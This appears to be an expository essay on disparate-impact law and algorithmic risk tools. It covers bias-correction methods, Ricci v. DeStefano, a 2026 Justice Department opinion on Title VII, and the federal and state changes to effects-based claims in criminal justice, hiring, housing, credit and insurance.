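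Separate cut-offs had a modest advantage over the training-only method in a test on about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. The university had admitted men and women at nearly the same rate, so Lipton and colleagues simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The training-only method raised the ratio of women's to men's admission rates from 0.714 to 0.776, its maximum. It also turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women. At the same accuracy, separate cut-offs raised the ratio to 0.783, and they could bring it to about 1 with a further loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

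*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) raises a longer-term concern about this kind of correction, which favours applicants in sub-fields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in machine learning. The method therefore penalises women who enter male-dominated fields. Developers also have a reason to add features that predict only sex or race, because these help the software close the gap. If the features revealed race completely, a training-only method could reproduce separate cut-offs exactly. Lipton and colleagues see no reason why the law should then treat the method more leniently than separate cut-offs.

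### Removing proxy effects

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, use race in training to stop other features from standing in for race, not to equalise detention rates. Other features stand in for race when a developer leaves it out.

Their invented example has 50 black and 50 white defendants, of whom 40 and 15 have criminal records. In a regression that includes race, a record raises the predicted chance of missing a court date by 54.1 percentage points, and being black raises it by 33.0. Without race, the weight on a record becomes

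0.541 + 0.330 × 0.505 = 0.707.

The 0.505 is the share of people with records who are black (73%) minus the share of people without records who are black (22%). Friends' arrests gained weight through the same arithmetic after a developer dropped the neighbourhood safety item. Yang and Dobbie call the additional 16.6 points a proxy effect.

To remove it, they include race when fitting the model, then give everyone the average value for race when making predictions. A record counts for 54.1 points whatever the defendant's race, and the gap in average predicted risk falls from 35 points to 27. They also propose fitting the model on white defendants only and applying it to everyone, which could help where biased policing has distorted black defendants' records.

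The first method would keep only what the answer to the neighbourhood safety item predicts among people of the same race. It would not correct for heavy patrols that make arrest more likely for everyone in an area, because that pattern also exists within each race.

Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on 264,379 cases of black and white men whom New York City courts had released before trial. Every input they examined, including age, current charge and past convictions, was correlated with race. The table gives the results if the courts had released half of these defendants.

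| Model | Black share of those released | Released defendants who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race left out | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Proxy effects removed | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Fitted on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

They estimate that removing proxy effects across the city would have freed about 3,500 more black defendants over five years, with 76 more missed court dates. Since the total number of releases is fixed, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have gone free. Black men made up 76% of the sample, so the figures imply that the model without race releases about 46% of black and 63% of white defendants. Removing proxy effects narrows that gap from about 17 points to 15, which is still well short of parity.

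### The firefighters of New Haven

The leading case on correcting a disparity is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had given firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Black and Hispanic candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and no black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. Eighteen firefighters who had passed, seventeen white and one Hispanic, then sued the city for disparate treatment.

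The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. The city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well, and the Court held that Title VII allows this only if an employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Besides the low ratio of pass rates, New Haven needed strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller disparity, and it had strong evidence of neither.

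Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, distinguished this from planning a test. Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A developer who compares models before using any of them therefore has a better defence than one who withdraws a tool after seeing whom it favours. A county would be planning a test if it dropped the neighbourhood safety item from next year's tool, but it would come closer to what New Haven did if it rescored defendants who already had a low score and a release date.

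The Court decided only what Title VII allows and left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia, in a separate opinion no other justice joined, wrote that the Court had merely postponed that question. He argued that disparate-impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" by making employers check the racial results of their policies and act on them. He reasoned that if the government may not discriminate by race, it presumably may not require employers to do so either. He suggested that the law might be upheld as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, but doubted that the statute worked this way, since it offers no good-faith defence.

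### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law from within the Justice Department, addressed Scalia's question in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion dated 9 June 2026. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, had asked whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the agency interprets them, and the office answered that they are not.

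The office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer liable for effects alone can never feel safe. The employer can justify its requirements, but the Uniform Guidelines make this expensive, with up to 34 "essential" items of documentation for a single kind of validation study. Hiring by race until the numbers look right may then be an easier way to avoid liability. The Constitution forbids the government to encourage private discrimination, so the office concludes that liability for effects alone is unconstitutional.

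The office does not ask for the provisions to be struck down. It reads them more narrowly, as a device for detecting probable intent, and makes three corrections to the usual reading:

1. A practice meets the business necessity standard if it is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumed to be job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability.
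2. The plaintiff must show from the first complaint onwards that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that other practices or outside factors did not.
3. The plaintiff must prove that an available alternative has a smaller disparity and works equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment stands.

The corrections share the rationale that when an employer refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity, a court can suspect intentional discrimination, because the employer has no obvious innocent reason to refuse. If the alternative is worse or costs more, the employer does have such a reason.

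The list of presumed job-related practices is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, since Duke Power lost over a diploma requirement and general tests without a finding of discriminatory intent. The office replies that the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests showed at least a serious risk of such intent. This is a fair reading of the company's history, but the Court did not base its decision on it.

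The office relies on two voting cases as authority to narrow the statute. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court revised its test for claims that an electoral map weakens a minority's votes. It read section 2 of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and required plaintiffs to offer an alternative map that meets the state's legitimate goals "just as well". In *Allen v. Milligan*, an unsigned order of 2 June 2026, the Court applied *Callais* to Alabama and let the state use a map that a lower court had blocked. Three justices dissented.

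The order describes *Callais* as resolving the tension between vote-dilution claims under the Voting Rights Act and "our colorblind Constitution". The office quotes this passage but replaces vote dilution and the Voting Rights Act with disparate impact and Title VII. It marks the substitutions with brackets, but the Court had said nothing about employment. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII Is Unconstitutional*, a law professor's post praising the office's opinion, suggests that *Allen* may prove more important than *Callais* because it extends *Callais*'s reasoning to equal protection. That may be a good forecast of what the Court will do, but it is not yet a holding about Title VII.

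### What this would mean for the neighbourhood safety item

In its opinion, the office writes that "facially race-neutral actions, when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance", are intentional discrimination against the group whose share falls. This bears directly on the choice of features. The office's reasoning about equal protection would apply to a county court as well as to an employer, because the court is part of the government.

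In the earlier example, dropping the item and refitting the tool reduced detentions in group B from 35 to 30 and raised them in group A from 25 to 26. Suppose group B is black and group A is white. If the county dropped the item to narrow the racial gap, the additional white detainee could claim intentional discrimination. The county would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored means. If the county dropped the item because defendants answer it unreliably, or because it adds almost nothing to the predictions, this objection would not apply, even though the tool and the detentions would be identical.

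A county that measured the gap before dropping the item would also create evidence against itself. It might have several reasons for dropping it, but the office quotes *Callais* for the rule that strict scrutiny applies if race "played a role" in a government decision. The legally safest course would be to decide on accuracy alone and never calculate the disparity. The county then couldn't use racial gaps to choose among equally accurate models, or use any training method that aims to reduce the gap.

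The office's sentence conflicts with its own third correction. An employer is still liable if it refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity. If it adopts the alternative to avoid that liability, it is acting to change the racial result, which the office calls intentional discrimination. One could reconcile the two by saying that the employer is only removing a barrier that serves no purpose. That reasoning would also cover a county that drops a useless question because it burdens black defendants.

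The legal support for the sentence is also thin. Apart from *Callais*, the office cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2024). An appeals court had upheld a Virginia school's race-neutral admissions policy, which challengers said the school board adopted to change the racial mix of its pupils. Alito's dissent is not law, although the Court's refusal to hear the case does not mean it endorsed the appeals court's ruling.

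### The replies

The text of the 1991 Act is the strongest argument against the three corrections. It requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and Title VII defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of production and persuasion. A presumption that common requirements are job-related shifts that burden to the plaintiff. The office's standard is also more lenient than the one in *Wards Cove*, which Congress had told courts not to follow on this point.

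When the office quotes the statute on alternatives, it again adds words in brackets, "an equally effective", and cites *Wards Cove* for them, although Congress restored the earlier, unsettled law on this point too. The office's demand for proof of causation has much better support, because Congress kept that requirement.

The Act also treats disparate impact as a separate wrong. It provides that business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination, which would be odd if disparate impact were only a means of proving intent. The office answers that courts should avoid reading a statute in a way that raises serious constitutional doubts. That principle applies only where the text allows another reading, so the dispute is over how far the Act's text allows one.

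Both sides cite *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, in support of their position. The office relies on the Court's warnings that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, that defendants need leeway to explain their policies, and that a "robust causality requirement" should protect them from pressure to adopt quotas. But the Court accepted that the statute covers effects without intent, and then offered these warnings as limits within which such claims are lawful. It also wrote that housing authorities may pursue diversity by race-neutral means, and that "mere awareness of race" does not doom such an effort from the outset. These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that any neutral action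 meant to alter racial balance is discrimination.

A group of former EEOC leaders, including chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, they argue that Title VII was never limited to motive, because since 1964 it has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They accuse the office of relying on Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* while ignoring how the majority resolved the conflict between the two kinds of claim. They also distinguish *Callais*, which arose from deliberate redistricting by race, whereas the remedy for a bad hiring test is usually to stop using it, which doesn't require sorting anyone by race.

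The former leaders add that the office gives no evidence that disparate-impact law pushes employers into race-based decisions. New Haven is one example, but the city lost, so the law already punishes employers who overreact. The office takes the same case as proof of strong pressure, because New Haven discriminated even though it faced no real liability. Settling the disagreement would require evidence from more than one city on how often employers respond to a disparity by changing a test and how often by preferring candidates of one race.

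Several scholars defend the use of race in designing a model. Yang and Dobbie argue that equal protection forbids different treatment because of race, and that their method uses race to prevent such treatment. They note that courts have not applied strict scrutiny to every official use of race, and cite rulings that allowed racial descriptions of suspects and census questions about race. They also quote Harned and Wallach, who defend a "middle ground" in which a system uses race during training but not when it makes decisions. Prince and Schwarcz disagree, describing the method as explicit discrimination that prevents other discrimination.

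Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, warns that the law could permit biased tools while forbidding the methods that correct them. Xiang proposes asking what caused a disparity. Anti-discrimination statutes forbid decisions made "because of" a protected trait, so on this view, using race to cancel an effect of race, such as a proxy effect, would be easier to defend than using it to reach a target, such as equal detention rates. Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that disparate-impact law suits algorithms better than the human decisions it was made for, because a model's outputs are reproducible and its biases measurable. They build on Eisler's separate argument that the doctrine is constitutional.

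These arguments support some of the four corrections better than others. Separate cut-offs remain the easiest to attack, although Lipton and colleagues found that they preserve accuracy best. Dropping a feature is the easiest to defend, because every defendant then faces the same questions and weights, which can be set without using race. The office's objection to it depends entirely on motive. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), an action is discriminatory if officials chose it at least partly "because of" its harm to a group, and not merely in spite of it. A county that wants fewer unnecessary detentions of black defendants does not necessarily want more detentions of white ones, even if it can foresee them. The main uncertainty is whether courts will keep accepting that distinction.

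### Whom the opinion binds

The opinion does not bind courts, amend Title VII or overrule *Griggs*. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and states can enforce their own laws. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability* makes the same point and says the opinion affects only federal agencies with enforcement powers. Law firms disagree about which of these agencies it binds. The National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all of them, while Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. On that reading, it would not bind the other agencies that issued the Uniform Guidelines with the EEOC.

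The office also excluded age discrimination from its opinion, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. The opinion therefore does not address the age claims in *Mobley v. Workday*.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing hiring tools for disparities. If they stop, they may miss a problem for which applicants can still sue, but if they continue and change a tool because of the results, they may give the EEOC evidence of intentional discrimination. The Volokh Conspiracy post predicts that the agency will sue firms for such race-conscious decisions, which would finally bring the constitutional question before a court.

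## Where a disparate-impact claim can be brought

The county that defended the neighbourhood safety item and the statute it was sued under are both hypothetical. Real federal laws apply versions of the disparate-impact test to employers, landlords and, less certainly, lenders. None of them lets a criminal defendant challenge a risk tool for falling more heavily on one race without good reason, although the item is used in criminal courts.

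### What the Constitution requires

A defendant can invoke the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that it forbids only purposeful discrimination. The police force in Washington, D.C., gave recruits a test of verbal ability, which black applicants failed about four times as often as white applicants. An appeals court applied the *Griggs* standard and ruled against the police. The Supreme Court reversed because *Griggs* interprets a statute and the rejected applicants had relied on the Constitution. Justice White feared that a constitutional rule against unequal effects would endanger many taxes, welfare rules and licensing laws that burden poor people most. That is a good reason to keep such a rule out of the Constitution, but it shouldn't stop legislatures from adopting a narrower one for risk tools.

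In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court applied the requirement of discriminatory purpose to sentencing. Warren McCleskey, a black man, was on death row in Georgia for killing a white police officer. His lawyers relied on a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases, in which 11% of defendants with white victims were sentenced to death, compared with 1% of those with black victims. After adjustment for 39 other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed that the study was valid but ruled against McCleskey, five to four, because he had not proved that anyone in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose.

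Justice Powell's majority opinion distinguished death sentences from hiring, where courts had accepted statistics as evidence of intent. He reasoned that each jury is different and weighs many facts about the case before it, so a statewide pattern is weak evidence of any one jury's motives. This reasoning fits a risk tool poorly, since the tool applies the same weights to everyone. A study of its scores can show exactly how much one answer added to a particular defendant's score, but not why the county chose the tool. Under *Feeney*, proving that officials foresaw the harm to one group is not enough to prove discriminatory intent.

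Suppose a black defendant proves that dropping the neighbourhood safety item and refitting the tool would reduce detentions of black people with almost no loss of accuracy. An employer facing comparable evidence from a rejected applicant would be at serious risk of losing the case. The defendant, however, still has to prove that the county kept the item at least partly because it would lead to the detention of more black people. The county's refusal to adopt an equally good tool might help him, since courts may infer purpose from the surrounding circumstances. But the county can easily answer this if it bought a standard questionnaire and never thought about the item.

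### The federal funding rules

Until recently, rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act offered another possible basis for a claim. Title VI forbids race discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, as many police forces, courts and probation offices do. The statute covers only intentional discrimination, but the Justice Department's rules, dating from 1966, also barred recipients from using "criteria or methods of administration" with discriminatory effects. A county's risk tool could have counted as one of those methods.

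Criminal defendants could not enforce these rules themselves after *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about Alabama's decision to give its driving test only in English. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that private parties may sue under Title VI over intentional discrimination but may not sue to enforce the rules on discriminatory effects. That left enforcement to the federal agencies, which could investigate a recipient and ultimately cut off its funding.

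In a final rule that took effect on 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) repealed its rules on discriminatory effects and announced that it would no longer pursue recipients of federal funds for disparate impact under Title VI. It argued that a rule cannot forbid what the statute permits, and that liability for unintended disparities pushes recipients to balance outcomes by race. *Sandoval* gives the first argument some support, because the Court described the rules as in "considerable tension" with its reading of Title VI. But the Court assumed for that case that the rules were valid, and acknowledged that five justices had taken that view in 1983. The Office of Legal Counsel later used the second argument against Title VII.

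Other agencies have followed. The Department of Transportation (2026) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules on 11 June 2026. The Education Department rescinded its standard in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department. Private parties already could not enforce these rules, so now that they are repealed, nobody can bring a disparate-impact claim against a recipient of federal funds under Title VI.

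### *Loomis* and the right to accurate information

Eric Loomis brought the best-known challenge to COMPAS, which did not concern race. Prosecutors in Wisconsin linked him to a drive-by shooting, which he denied taking part in. He then pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

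Loomis argued that the sentence violated his right to due process because he could not check the tool's secret formula, the scores described groups and not him as an individual, and the tool took account of his sex. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records on which his scores were based, that the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and that using sex made the predictions more accurate. It noted that he had not brought an equal protection claim. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

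The Wisconsin court limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry written warnings, including one that some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk. Judges who read this warning learn that a disparity may exist, but not which inputs cause it or how far to discount a particular score, and the tool itself stays the same.

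Later rulings have also mostly concerned access and accuracy. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas appeals court held that a defendant was entitled to see his full risk assessment, including the questions and answers, not just a summary of the scores. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the prison service had broken a statutory duty to use accurate information by relying on risk tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, including one for discrimination.

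A defendant challenging the neighbourhood safety item may have a more promising argument based on accuracy than on race. A Wisconsin defendant can seek a new sentence if the judge relied on inaccurate information. If a judge treats a high Social Environment score as a prediction of crime, the defendant can argue that the judge misunderstood what the score measures. He would not need statistics on other defendants or proof of anyone's motive. *State v. Samsa* is an obstacle because the court accepted that need scores could help predict behaviour, but it was decided before *Loomis* limited how judges may use COMPAS.

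### Proposals and statutes for criminal courts

Andrew Selbst argued in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017) that existing law does little about discriminatory effects from software that predicts where crime will occur or who will commit it. He proposed that, before adopting such software, police publish an impact statement modelled on those that federal agencies prepare for projects that may harm the environment. The police would have to compare the available designs, estimate how well each works and how it would affect different groups, and respond to public comments.

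For a risk tool, such a statement could report the accuracy and racial gap with and without the neighbourhood safety item, which is the evidence missing from the public record. But it would not require anyone to choose the better design. Environmental law has the same limitation, since an agency may go ahead with a damaging project once it has properly described the damage. A county could report that the item widens the racial gap and does not improve accuracy, and still keep it.

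Aziz Huq, in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), proposed instead to judge a tool by whether its use leaves a racial minority worse off overall, counting the harm of detention to families and neighbourhoods as well as the benefit of any crime prevented. This test fits the moral complaint better than comparing detention rates, but a court would find the overall effect much harder to measure.

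A few legislatures have passed laws on risk tools. Idaho's 2019 law opens pretrial tools to public inspection and stops their makers from withholding information as a trade secret. An earlier version of the bill also required proof that a tool was free of bias, but legislators removed that requirement. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to check each year whether federal prisoners in the same risk category reoffend at different rates depending on their demographic group. This tests calibration, not parity, so a tool could pass while placing a much larger share of black prisoners than of white prisoners in the high-risk category.

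California's Racial Justice Act of 2020, written partly in response to *McCleskey*, gives defendants the closest thing to a disparate-impact claim. A defendant can challenge a conviction or sentence without proving intent, for example by showing that people of his race receive longer sentences than others who committed similar offences in similar circumstances. The prosecution can answer with race-neutral reasons, but a reason influenced by systemic or institutional bias does not count as race-neutral. If a prosecutor explained longer sentences by higher risk scores, the defendant could reply that the scores reflect where the police patrol. The Act covers charges, convictions and sentences, so it is less useful for challenging a bail decision.

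Two years after *Sandoval*, Illinois enacted a broader civil rights law that copies the language of the federal funding rules and lets people sue state and local government over discriminatory effects. In 2013 an appeals court relied on it to let Chicago residents challenge how the city assigned police officers to neighbourhoods. A county office that scores defendants might face a similar suit. If the plaintiffs won, the court could force the office to change the tool, but this would not automatically reopen anyone's sentence.

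### Rules and statutes

People can still bring disparate-impact claims outside the criminal courts, but the federal government has largely stopped supporting them. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directs agencies to give such cases low priority and to review their rules, and it withdraws presidential approval of the Justice Department's Title VI rules.

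The order contrasts equal opportunity with equal outcomes, and says that differences in outcome create a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" even if nobody intended to discriminate. This overstates the law, because showing a difference in outcomes is only the first step of a claim. People who want to use disparate impact to enforce parity make much the same mistake, although they draw the opposite conclusion.

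Only Congress can repeal a statute, so an executive order cannot do it. An agency can withdraw its own rules if it follows the proper procedure. The effect of withdrawing a rule therefore depends on where the ban on unjustified disparate effects comes from. Under Title VI, the ban came only from agency rules, so repealing them ended it. Congress wrote the ban into the employment statute, and the Supreme Court has interpreted the wording of the housing statute to include it. The ban's legal basis in credit is disputed.

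### Hiring

Title VII still contains the three-step test. Applicants and employees can sue private firms and public employers, but must first file a charge with the EEOC. In September 2025 the agency told its staff to close charges that rested only on disparate impact, leaving those workers to sue on their own. A plaintiff who wins on disparate impact alone can recover back pay and have the practice stopped, but cannot get compensatory or punitive damages. Lawyers therefore have less reason to take small cases, so the loss of EEOC enforcement makes these claims harder to pursue even though the statute has not changed.

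The EEOC also plans to withdraw the Uniform Guidelines. Its agenda scheduled a final rule for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027 (The National Law Review, *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda*, 2026). Law360 reported that the agency sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, but the agency does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, has already deleted references to the Guidelines from its own regulations, citing the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion.

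Withdrawing the Guidelines could make things harder for employers. The National Law Review points out that they would still have to justify a test with a disparate impact, but without official guidance on how to do it. Courts might keep using the Guidelines' methods, since these draw on decades of research and on Supreme Court decisions. A separate proposal, which still has to go through public comment, would end the duty to keep records that show how a selection process affects each race and sex. This proposal matters more to plaintiffs, who need those records to calculate selection rates.

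Criminal records are the hiring feature closest to the inputs of a court's risk tool, and the EEOC has changed its position on them too. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the agency voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with a criminal history. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* confirms that the agency has revoked it. A rejected applicant can still bring a case like *El v. SEPTA*, because that decision interpreted Title VII itself.

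In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues that the 1964 Act already sets the right test for hiring software, which is whether the software measures what the job requires. Burrows regards traditional civil rights law as one of the few tools available until Congress passes laws on AI. This fairly describes the federal position, although some states now have rules written for automated decisions.

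### Housing

The Fair Housing Act covers sales, rentals, mortgages and related services. People can sue under it without first complaining to an agency, so housing claims depend less on who runs the government. But disparate-impact claims under the Act depend on *Inclusive Communities*, a 5–4 Supreme Court decision, and three of the five justices in the majority have since left the Court.

The federal housing department, HUD, has rewritten its rule for disparate-impact claims twice, although a court blocked the 2020 version before it took effect. In January 2026, it proposed removing the rule and leaving the matter to judges (HUD, 2026). It argued that case law has changed and that the rule carries little weight because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

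HUD gave the public only 30 days to comment, on the grounds that removing the rule would not affect anyone's rights or obligations. In its notice, HUD also justified the removal by asserting that its rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes varied. These statements cannot both be entirely right, because removing a legal presumption would change the parties' positions. The notice's summary of the current rule better supports the first statement because, according to the summary, a practice with a discriminatory effect may still be lawful if the defendant can justify it.

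A second proposal, published in August, would remove disparate impact from HUD's Title VI rules, which apply to recipients of its funding. HUD (2026) argued that *Sandoval* had created a mismatch, because the department could pursue claims over effects but private plaintiffs could not. Repeal would end the mismatch by stopping the department from pursuing them too. Neither proposal appears to be final as of early December 2026. Even if HUD adopts both, a tenant could still sue a screening company under the Fair Housing Act, as Mary Louis did in the SafeRent case. The judge would then have to take the details of the test from earlier decisions, which differ between regions.

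### Credit

The law has changed most for borrowers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised an "effects test" based on *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, effective 21 July, that removed this test. According to the summary on the CFPB's page *12 CFR Part 1002*, the regulation now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

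Lenders remain liable for using a neutral feature as a proxy if they designed or applied it intending to help or harm a protected group. Under the new rule, a bank would still break the law if it chose neighbourhood crime in order to turn away black applicants, but not if its software selected the feature because it predicted default, even if the feature added very little to the predictions.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The ban used to cover practices such as keeping branches out of black neighbourhoods, but now covers only statements and images. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC)'s *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the change also protects some statements that cite crime statistics. NCLC campaigns for borrowers and helps to represent plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the rule.

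The dispute over the effects test is about the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court held that an anti-discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act have such language. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait and has no equally clear reference to effects, which is the CFPB's best argument. NCLC replies that Congress had *Griggs* in mind, since a Senate committee report on the Act endorsed its approach, and that Congress later amended the Act several times without rejecting the effects test. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact.

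A borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act, but must now persuade a judge that the CFPB has misread the law. The judge need not defer to the bureau, for the same reason HUD gave for abandoning its own rule. According to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide for lenders by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau.

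Two lawsuits could settle the matter sooner. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued in Washington, D.C., to have the rule set aside. It argues that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB did not properly assess the costs or answer the more than 60,000 comments it received, and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue it. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit, in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) describes this suit for NCLC in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, and Law360 also counts it as the second in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The first suit does not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. A win on procedure alone would not decide what the Act means.

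Mortgage applicants have more options than applicants for car loans or credit cards, because they can also bring claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many lenders that are not banks, has also stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the agency's view that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to take race into account.

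### Insurance

No federal statute bans disparate impact in insurance generally. The Fair Housing Act covers home insurance, as *American Family* established, and customers can sue under it. In *Huskey v. State Farm* (2023), a federal judge in Illinois let a black homeowner pursue a claim that the company's fraud-detection software subjected black customers to more delay and paperwork. But state law can block such a claim by authorising the practice the customer objects to, as *Ojo* shows.

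Car, life and other insurance fall mainly under state law, which usually forbids "unfair discrimination". This traditionally means charging different prices to people with the same expected costs, so insurers may normally use an accurate predictor whatever its effect on racial groups. Colorado changed the test in a 2021 law on insurers' use of outside data and algorithms. Under that law, which the insurance commissioner enforces, a practice is unfair if it correlates with race or another protected trait and produces worse outcomes for people with that trait than its relation to losses and costs can reasonably explain. An insurer that used neighbourhood crime would have to show that the feature raised prices no more than the additional claims justified, which is stricter than showing that it predicts claims.

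### State law

States can keep or create disparate-impact claims whatever federal agencies do. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) lists housing, lending, employment, education and health care as the areas covered, but not criminal justice. The guidance creates no new rights, but the attorneys general use it to warn companies that their states intend to fill part of the gap in enforcement.

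NCLC reports that Maryland added a ban on discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026, and that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may forbid practices with a disparate impact. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states whose strict rules remain in place. Banks that operate nationally may therefore keep testing their models for disparate impact.

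Several states have applied the idea specifically to automated decisions:

- Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.
- California's employment regulations have covered automated hiring systems since October 2025, and they treat an employer's testing for bias as relevant evidence.
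- New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover jobs, housing and credit, among other areas, and extend to automated tools.

The Illinois ban on zip codes is the closest of these to a rule about neighbourhood features. But it only forbids using zip codes as a proxy, so an employer who uses them for another reason, such as to estimate the length of a commute, could argue that it hasn't broken the law.

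Colorado tried to go further with its AI Act of 2024, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", defined to include unlawful differences in impact. The Act covered employment, housing, lending, insurance and several other fields, and only the attorney general could enforce it. In 2025 the legislature postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026 to allow time for a rewrite, so the 2024 text may not reflect companies' current duties. A federal executive order of December 2025 singled out the Act for criticism and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Like the order on disparate impact, it cannot repeal a statute by itself.

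Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and specifies that a disparate impact is not enough on its own to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce it. But Texas's employment statute still has the same three-step disparate-impact test as Title VII, so a rejected applicant can challenge hiring software under that statute.

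### The claims compared

The table covers claims based on effects alone. Anyone who can prove intent has other options in most of these settings.

| Decision | Source of law | Who can sue | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, sentencing and parole | Equal protection | Nobody, without proof of purpose | Unchanged since *Washington v. Davis* |
| Decisions by federally funded police, courts and probation offices | Justice Department rules under Title VI | Nobody; formerly the federal government | Repealed in December 2025 |
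| Convictions and sentences in California | Racial Justice Act | Defendants | In force |
| State and local government decisions in Illinois | Civil Rights Act of 2003 | People affected | In force |
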